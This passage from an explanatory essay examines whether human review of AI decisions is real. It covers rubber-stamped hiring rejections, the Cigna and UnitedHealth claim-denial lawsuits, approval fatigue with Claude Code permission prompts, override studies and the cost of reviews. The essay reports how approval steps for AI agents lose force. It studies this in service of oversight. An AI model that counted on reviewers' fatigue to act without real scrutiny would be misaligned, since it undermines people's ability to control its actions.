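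One manager can therefore review some candidates carefully and others only as a formality on the same afternoon. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and might deny one an interview over a poor answer, but nobody reads the red candidates' answers, so even a brilliant one would not help. An employer that checked its process by asking only about successful applicants would find that someone had weighed each of their applications carefully.

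The manager's behaviour makes sense for the employer. With 200 applicants for five jobs, the employer loses little by overlooking a sixth good candidate, though that candidate loses much more. As with refused loans, the mistakes stay hidden, so managers can go on trusting a red label for years even if it is often wrong.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. That would count as real involvement, but at ten minutes a candidate, 200 applicants would take more than 33 hours. The ICO acknowledges that this conflicts with firms' reason for buying these tools, which is to reduce human labour. It also says that helping to design the scoring model does not count as involvement in each decision, because the designers finish their work long before any particular candidate applies.

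The findings came from conversations with employers that volunteered, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. Its executive summary is more cautious than the chapter, concluding that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, and gives no number. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations by the end of March.

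### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known allegation of approval without review concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares a treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match the insurer's list. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* includes the same figures.

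At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the credit officer's 3.5 minutes each, they would take 17,500 hours. No doctor can assess medical need in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors were signing decisions the software had already made.

Cigna disputes this picture. It describes PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, and points out that the review happens after patients have received them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether the term applies matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple lookup table as easily as that of a neural network.

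Bulk processing is easier to defend when a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. A doctor who studies the file may have nothing to add, and the insurer could reasonably let software apply the rule. But then it should not tell patients that a doctor evaluates their claims. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

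### Scoring staff on agreement

The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, are about targets more than speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for older patients who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need to stay.

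Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how insurers used these estimates, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

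In Walter's case, a doctor used a prediction about similar patients as a reason to end one patient's care. The case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and involved a different insurer. A single case can't show how often this happened.

STAT later reported that NaviHealth pressed its staff to keep to the algorithm's predictions. The company first set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, then narrowed it to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who did not keep close to the predictions could lose their jobs, according to an award entry for the series, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

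The 1% target applied to stays overall, so it did not forbid any single exception, but it left little room for exceptions. Suppose a care coordinator has 30 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each. That is 510 days in total, and 1% of it is about five days. If one patient develops an infection and stays an extra week, the coordinator misses the target unless another patient goes home early. If the predictions were right on average, early and late departures would roughly cancel out and the target would be easy to meet. The target would put pressure on staff mainly when patients needed more care than the software predicted, which is when staff judgment would be most useful.

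The same thing would happen at the lender if managers expected officers to agree with the system 98% of the time. An officer with 120 files could then override it at most twice. If the system was wrong about 12 of them, at least ten mistakes would go through, no matter how skilled the officer was or how long they spent reading. Managers can have decent reasons for tracking agreement, such as spotting careless or biased officers, but a target for agreement limits how many mistakes reviewers can correct.

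### What the company says, and what the Senate found

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, physicians who, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

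Even on this account, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though the company stresses that they use their own clinical judgment. Each review gives the insurer a chance to stop paying. A prediction of 16.6 days could therefore affect when a doctor considers ending a patient's care, even if that doctor never sees the prediction.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several automation projects. In early 2021 the company tested a model that produced "faster handle times" and more denials. According to an internal committee's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers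 had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. Another tool cut six to ten minutes from the average review, though a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence.

The committee's explanation may be right, because software can find things that tired reviewers overlook. The Senate investigators did not establish that automation caused the rise in denials, and they found the figures troubling whether software or people made the decisions. The figures also cover requests for approval before care begins, while the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when care should end. They are weak evidence about what nH Predict did, but stronger evidence that the company judged its review tools partly by how much time they saved.

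### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

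No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, explicitly left that question for later. But it required the company to hand over documents about the software's purpose, the company's internal AI review board, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether the company punished staff for disagreeing with the predictions, an allegation that so far rests mostly on STAT's reporting.

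In September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of all affected patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Both dates may slip, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed one expert deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for the others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

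The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is an allegation from this lawsuit. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 20 of every 10,000 denials would be appealed and 18 reversed. The other 9,980 might be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90%, but nobody can calculate it from these numbers.

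The Cigna case is also undecided. The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". One plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the judge to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' class certification brief, with further briefs due until March 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Humana faces a similar suit over its use of naviHealth.

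### Who gets the blame

A firm can discourage overrides without setting a target if it notices only some mistakes. Suppose the credit officer follows the system on 110 files and overrides it on ten. The system is wrong on 11 of the 110, and managers blame the software for those mistakes. Seven of the overrides correct a mistake and three introduce one, so the lender gains overall. But each of the three new mistakes is recorded with the officer's name and written justification, while the seven corrections look like any other good decision. If the officer had overridden nothing, 18 mistakes would have gone through, but managers would have blamed the software for all of them.

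Firms can also care about only one kind of error. The Senate investigators found that the insurer CVS tested a model built to maximise approvals and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought should be denied. CVS called these "mistake" approvals. A reviewer in a firm that counts mistaken approvals but not mistaken denials would soon learn to err towards denial.

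Blame can fall on the reviewer even when they did what the firm wanted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

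One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed it was shut, and early accounts emphasised their errors. Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been watching a television show on a phone, so the concept doesn't always describe an innocent person. Still, Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, which people do badly even when they try.

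The credit officer with 120 files could easily end up in this position. If the bakery defaults, an investigator will find that a trained employee approved the loan and had full authority to refuse it, but the investigator may not ask who set the quota.

The insurance cases only partly fit Elish's pattern, because the patients sued the companies and not the doctors who signed the denials. But UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians made those decisions. That defence is correct if they did, but their signatures would help protect the company even if they signed without deciding anything. A firm may therefore have a reason to keep a human approval step that almost never changes a decision, and little reason to check whether it does.

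### Losing the ability to disagree

An officer who rarely judges a loan unaided may get worse at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves people the difficult cases but takes away the routine practice that prepared them for those cases. In lending, this could become a cycle. As officers lose skill, their overrides get worse, so managers have a better reason to discourage overrides and raise the caseload, and officers then get even less practice.

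The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

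The drop may have a cause other than lost skill, since three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a polyp. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too, unless the AI made the doctors worse while it was switched on. Doctors may also have concentrated less without the AI because they had got used to its help, a habit they might quickly reverse.

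The study therefore gives a lender reason to check how well its officers judge without the software, but it doesn't estimate how fast that judgment will decline. It also leaves out people who join after the software arrives. A new officer who spends most of the day confirming recommendations may never acquire the skill that an officer with ten years' experience of reading files stands to lose.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

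AI agents can ask for approval far more often than a loan system does, because one task may involve dozens of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. That figure doesn't show that users had stopped reading, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But reading the next request carefully seems less worthwhile to users who approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic called the result approval fatigue.

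Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

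This seems plausible, and it is more encouraging than the red candidates or the bulk denials. But people who no longer approve actions in advance have more actions left to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruption doesn't prove that they oversee the agent better. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start. And most of these users were writing software, where they can usually undo a bad change. A procurement manager who moved from approving an agent's payments to watching them might notice a mistake just as quickly, but only after the agent had made the payment.

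## Do results improve when a person has the last word?

A lender could let its officers actually decide each case by cutting their caseload, dropping targets for agreeing with the system and no longer punishing overrides. Its decisions might still get worse, because officers could override the system's correct recommendations as well as its mistakes.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI system judges 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 80 of its recommendations, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 50 new ones. That leaves 900 + 30 − 50 = 880 right decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

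This reviewer has some skill. The system is wrong 10% of the time, so 80 random overrides would catch about eight of its errors, and the reviewer caught 30. But the other 50 overrides rejected correct recommendations, so the results got worse. With two options and equally costly mistakes, overrides help only if more than half of them catch AI errors. With more options, the required share is higher, because a procurement manager who rightly rejects the supplier the software recommends may pick another bad one.

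Overrides that lower accuracy can still save money when one kind of error costs more than the other. In the earlier lending example, approving a bad borrower cost the lender 4 and refusing a good one cost it 1. If all 80 overrides turned approvals into refusals, the lender would save 120 on the bad borrowers and lose 50 on the good ones, a gain of 70. If all 80 turned refusals into approvals, it would gain 30 and lose 200. Overriding approvals pays if more than 20% of those overrides correct errors, but for refusals the threshold is 80%. A lender that judged its officers by accuracy alone might therefore ban profitable overrides.

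Firms can rarely get these numbers from their own records, because they see how the chosen option turned out but not how the rejected one would have. Researchers get around this by comparing managers who override often with managers who seldom do, or by persuading a firm to ignore some overrides at random.

### Overruling a hiring test and a stocking tool

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, took the first approach. They studied 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, something like data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that labelled each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

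Hoffman and colleagues estimated from data on nearly 266,000 hires that people hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. But some of the 445 managers who used it made many more exceptions than others, such as hiring a yellow applicant and passing over a green one. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires left 6% to 7% sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, more exceptions should have led to better hires.

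Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Once hired, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, so the researchers checked output per hour at the six firms that supplied it. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

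The study was observational, and the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The result held in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often. Managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from bad choices. Since every firm left the final choice to its managers, the study can't show how well the test would have done without them.

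*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain products from the retailer's stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

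Within that average, the merchants' overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may have heard about it from suppliers and garages. After ten years, the sales data would contain most of what the merchant knows.

### Choosing which overrides to allow

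These older studies seem to support taking discretion away, but recent work in retail has tried to keep the good overrides and block the bad ones. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (2026), a study of smart vending machines, found that filtering people's interventions reduced excess stock without losing sales. The policy still used what people knew and required no redesign of the algorithm or extra training.

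Zalando, a large European online retailer, lets algorithms set most of its prices, but managers monitor them and can intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how these interventions affected the firm's results. The experiments involved more than 700,000 products, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the project. The first experiment concentrated on products where a forecast of profit margins predicted that human intervention would do badly. It therefore tested the overrides a firm would most want to block, not the value of human judgment in general.

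The vending result suggests that a firm doesn't have to choose between accepting every override and accepting none. But it also supports the older warning, since a filter for overrides can only help if some of them do harm. Such a filter would be harder to build for loans, which take much longer than vending stock to show results.

An override can also affect later decisions. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, describes a model by Maxime Cohen and co-authors in which managers who override a price also change the sales data that the algorithm learns from. If a manager cuts the price of a coat, the algorithm gets data on how many people buy it at a price it would not have tried. An officer who approves a few applicants against the system's advice could likewise give the lender rare evidence about whether such people repay. Even a bad override can teach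 the lender something, but it would learn more by approving a few of these applicants at random, because officers pick the ones they like.

### When people with AI beat both alone

Whether human review appears to improve results often depends on whether a firm compares its reviewers with people working alone or with the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

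Much depended on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design, and AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
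| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues explain this with the hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would have no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This explanation seems plausible.

The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions with a fixed set of options, which include most of the business decisions discussed here. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as creating text or images, although that gain by itself could have been due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference on average.

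"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a firm often doesn't know in advance which one will be better. Picking the winner after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its performance. The results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers whose jobs didn't depend on the outcome. The systems were also much weaker than those of late 2026. In over 95% of cases, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so the analysis mostly covers what firms call having a human in the loop and provides much less evidence about other ways of combining people and AI.

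A later medical trial fits the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it, either because they rejected its answers or because they never got those answers from it. This was a single trial using written cases instead of patients, but it illustrates that underreliance can waste as much accuracy as overreliance.

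### A better division of work in breast screening

Adding AI to Swedish breast screening improved cancer detection. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were equally likely to get a correct all-clear.

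Catching more cancers at screening could be less useful if the extra ones were harmless, so the trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not substantially worse. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

The radiologists read every scan instead of approving the AI's recommendations. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. If the lender worked this way, it would send the riskiest files to a second officer instead of giving one officer 120 recommendations to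 confirm.

The difference is only partial, because the AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, which could have influenced them much as a recommendation would. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from this help and how much from the division of work.

The Swedish trial also does not show that radiologists with AI did better than AI alone, because no group had its scans read only by AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many. The first trial is therefore very good evidence for changing the standard method, but weaker evidence that radiologists are still essential to finding cancers.

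### Independent mistakes

A second reader is useful because two readers make different mistakes. If the lending system that is right 90% of the time and the officer who is right 80% of the time make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 74% of files and be right on 97% of those. On the other 26%, the system will be right about 70% of the time.

If a second officer, who is also right 80% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, settles the disagreements without seeing either earlier answer, accuracy rises to 92.8%. The two officers improve on the system even though each is less accurate than it is, because the system's mistakes are likely to be among the cases where the first officer disagrees with it.

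There is some evidence for this effect. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out. In breast screening, researchers have also tried using AI as a third reader while hiding its results from the radiologists. In one version, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans above a certain risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

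Ordinary approval loses much of this benefit because an officer who sees the recommendation first may anchor on it, which makes agreement weaker evidence that the system is right. The officers' mistakes could also be related to the system's for other reasons. If both overrate businesses that opened last spring, they will agree on those loans and be wrong.

### What people know that the system doesn't

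A person with the same information and goal as the system can add only judgment. People are more likely to add something when they have information the system lacks, as the merchants seem to have had about new car parts. The letter about the bakery's bankrupt customer is another example of such information.

That doesn't necessarily mean such people should have the last word. Drawing on the car parts experiment, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests letting the retailer's buyers choose which products to stock and having the algorithm use those choices to distribute stock among the stores. The buyers' knowledge would then inform the calculation instead of being used to override its result. Similarly, the lender could add the hotel letter to the file and score the application again. This works less well for information that is hard to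 write down, such as an owner's evasiveness about a missing tax return.

People can also help with unusual cases. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions a textbook that automated pricing raised to $23 million, and a mistake that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and lost some small sellers as much as £100,000. Almost anyone who saw those prices would have overridden them, because spotting the mistakes takes only general knowledge, which the pricing software lacked. Such overrides hardly affect the average accuracy of thousands of prices, but one of them can be worth more than all the other overrides combined. A simple limit on prices would also have caught both mistakes, so people are most valuable for unusual cases that nobody anticipated.

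People may also have goals that the system was not given. Suppose the purchasing software ranks box suppliers by price and reliability, and the manager chooses the second-ranked supplier because the manufacturer already depends on the first for its labels. That decision will look like a mistake if the firm scores it by price and reliability. The same problem affects any study that judges overrides by the system's target.

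A manager can also defend almost any bad override by mentioning a goal that nobody wrote down. Hoffman and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring something else managers might have been trying to achieve, and saw no improvement there either. A firm could similarly ask managers to name the other goal when they override a recommendation, and later check whether those decisions served it.

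### As models improve

Better models make it harder for the same reviewer to help. The reviewer at the start of this section caught 30% of the system's errors and wrongly overrode about 5.6% of its right answers. Suppose those two rates stay the same while the system changes:

| System's accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
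| 80% | 60 | 44 | 81.6% |
| 90% | 30 | 50 | 88.0% |
| 98% | 6 | 54 | 93.2% |

This reviewer improves results until the system is about 84% accurate, and worsens them after that. The reviewer behaves the same throughout, but a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn. A sensible reviewer would override less often as the system improved, and the remaining errors might be easier or harder for people to spot than the old ones, so the table shows a tendency rather than a forecast.

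Forecasting provides some of the best evidence of how quickly the human advantage can shrink. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions about coming events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The bots' score is zero if the teams do equally well and negative if the professionals do better. The bots scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026.

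*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the bots' score was −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When people and bots competed individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

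These forecasters predict far better than most managers, so a typical manager who overrides a good AI forecast of next quarter's demand on a hunch is probably making a mistake. But the tournaments mostly test judgment about public events. They don't show that an AI system could predict whether a bakery will repay a loan when only the credit officer has met its owner. As firms give AI systems access to emails, notes and recorded calls, the systems will gain some of the information that only staff had before, but it is unclear how much.

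Evenly matched teams can also make different mistakes. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The two teams must have erred on partly different questions, so combining their forecasts might have beaten both. An expert who is no better than the system could still be worth consulting, even if the expert no longer deserves an automatic right to overrule it.

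### Reasons other than accuracy

Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, in which case the useful question is how much AI helps the person, not whether it could do better alone.

One reason to give a person the last word is legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have grounds to accept a decision as properly made even if they dislike it. An employee facing dismissal may want to explain themselves to someone who can understand the explanation and reconsider. A system that predicts performance more accurately doesn't offer that, and neither does a manager who confirms whatever the system recommends, so the legitimacy argument supports human review only when the employee gets a real hearing. The argument is much stronger for dismissals than for choosing a box supplier.

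Accountability is another reason to give a person the last word. Sánchez observes that an identifiable, licensed clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, while responsibility for an algorithm's advice is spread among its developers, the organisation that deploys it and the people who use it. A named decision-maker gives the applicant someone to complain to and the firm someone to question. But naming someone achieves little if that person had no real control over the decision, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

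These benefits can come with lower accuracy. In the first example, the reviewer's overrides caused 20 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and some of those would be refusals of businesses that could have repaid. It would be odd to tell their owners that the process was more legitimate because a person made the mistake. A firm that accepts lower accuracy for legitimacy or accountability should at least know how much accuracy it is giving up and who bears the loss.

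People also need to be able to change the system's goal. A credit model trained to minimise defaults will keep doing so after a flood closes half the shops in a town, even if the lender's directors would rather take some losses than abandon their customers there. Even if the model predicted defaults perfectly, the lender would still need someone to decide that defaults were no longer the main concern.

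The directors could make that decision without giving a person the last word on every loan, by changing the target or suspending the system in the flooded area. But they would have to know that the target no longer suits them, and officers who still read applications and talk to shopkeepers would probably notice this first. A lender that removed those officers because their overrides lowered accuracy by two points might save money for years, but then not discover the flood's effects until defaults rose.

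## Which decisions can a firm safely hand over, and who should decide the rest?

The lender needs people who would notice a flood, but that doesn't mean a person has to approve everything its software does. Some decisions cost much less to get wrong than to check, and others cost much more. A firm can sort many of them with a simple calculation, as long as it knows when the calculation stops working.

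### When is a review worth what it costs?

Say the AI gets a share p₀ of decisions wrong when nobody reviews them, and a share p₁ are still wrong after a review. L is the average loss from a mistake, and c is the cost of one review. The expected cost per decision is then:

- Without review: p₀ × L
- With review: p₁ × L + c

A review is worth paying for if (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than c.

Compare an online shop that uses AI to settle refund requests with the small-business lender, and give both systems the same error rates.

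| | Refund | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per mistake | $40 | $5,000 |
| Wrong without review | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong after review | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a review | $1.50 | $30 |
| Expected cost without review | $1.20 | $150 |
| Expected cost with review | $0.80 + $1.50 = $2.30 | $100 + $30 = $130 |

The shop should let the software decide, and the lender should pay for the review. Reviewing 100 refunds costs the shop $150 and prevents one $40 mistake. Reviewing 100 loans costs the lender $3,000 and prevents one $5,000 mistake. At this error rate, reviewing refunds would save the shop money only if each mistake cost more than $150.

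The result depends heavily on p₁, which firms often guess. If reviewers spoil more good recommendations than they fix bad ones, as some of the override studies found, p₁ is higher than p₀ and even a free review leaves the firm worse off.

The shop can also review only some of its refunds. Perhaps a tenth of the requests are unusual, and the software gets 20% of those wrong but only about 1% of the rest. If a $1.50 review lowered the error rate on unusual requests to 12%, it would prevent an average of $3.20 in losses on each one. The shop should then review the unusual requests and leave the others alone.

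### Where the calculation goes wrong

An average loss doesn't show whether mistakes cluster. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month and its mistakes are unrelated, it will make about 300 of them and lose roughly $12,000, with little variation from month to month. The average would be the same if the software were normally perfect but had a 3% chance each month of receiving a faulty update, after which it got every request wrong until somebody noticed. But the loss would then come all at once, up to $400,000 every three years or so, which could close a small shop.

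Reviewing every request would cost $15,000 a month, more than the average monthly loss of $12,000, while checking 20 requests a day would cost about $900 a month. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of mistakes would almost certainly notice one among 20 wrong answers, so the shop would find the fault on the first day, after losing about $13,000. That would cut the average monthly loss to $400. When mistakes happen together, checking a small sample can be worth paying for even if a full review is not. The reviewer may also tend to make the same mistakes as the software, in which case a review barely reduces them.

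Irreversible harm is a different problem because expected cost doesn't show whether a firm could recover. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5,000, but losing $5 million would bankrupt a lender with $3 million in capital. A firm can also learn from reversible mistakes with little harm. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can apologise, pay and add the case to its error count. A firm that has published its customers' bank details can't take them back, and it would be absurd to wait for a few such mistakes in order to measure p₀.

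A mistake may also hurt someone other than the firm. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer $40 and saves the shop $40, at least until the customer goes elsewhere. A mistaken loan refusal might cost the lender $1,000 in lost profit and the bakery $20,000. If the lender counts only its own losses, each refusal costs it an average of $30 without review and $50 with review, so it would skip the review. Including the bakery's loss raises these costs to $630 and $450, which makes the review worthwhile. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to automate decisions whose mistakes harm other people, which is a good reason not to let firms alone decide what they may automate.

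Finally, many firms use the AI's own confidence to choose which cases a person sees. If the system is overconfident, reviewers won't see the cases where they would be most useful. Suppose the software reports 99.5% confidence on a group of loans. If that were accurate, even a perfect review would save only $25 a loan, less than the $30 it costs. But if the software is right on only 95% of those loans, each unreviewed one has an expected cost of $250, and a reviewer who caught a third of the mistakes would save about $83 a loan.

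### Adjusting the AI's authority over time

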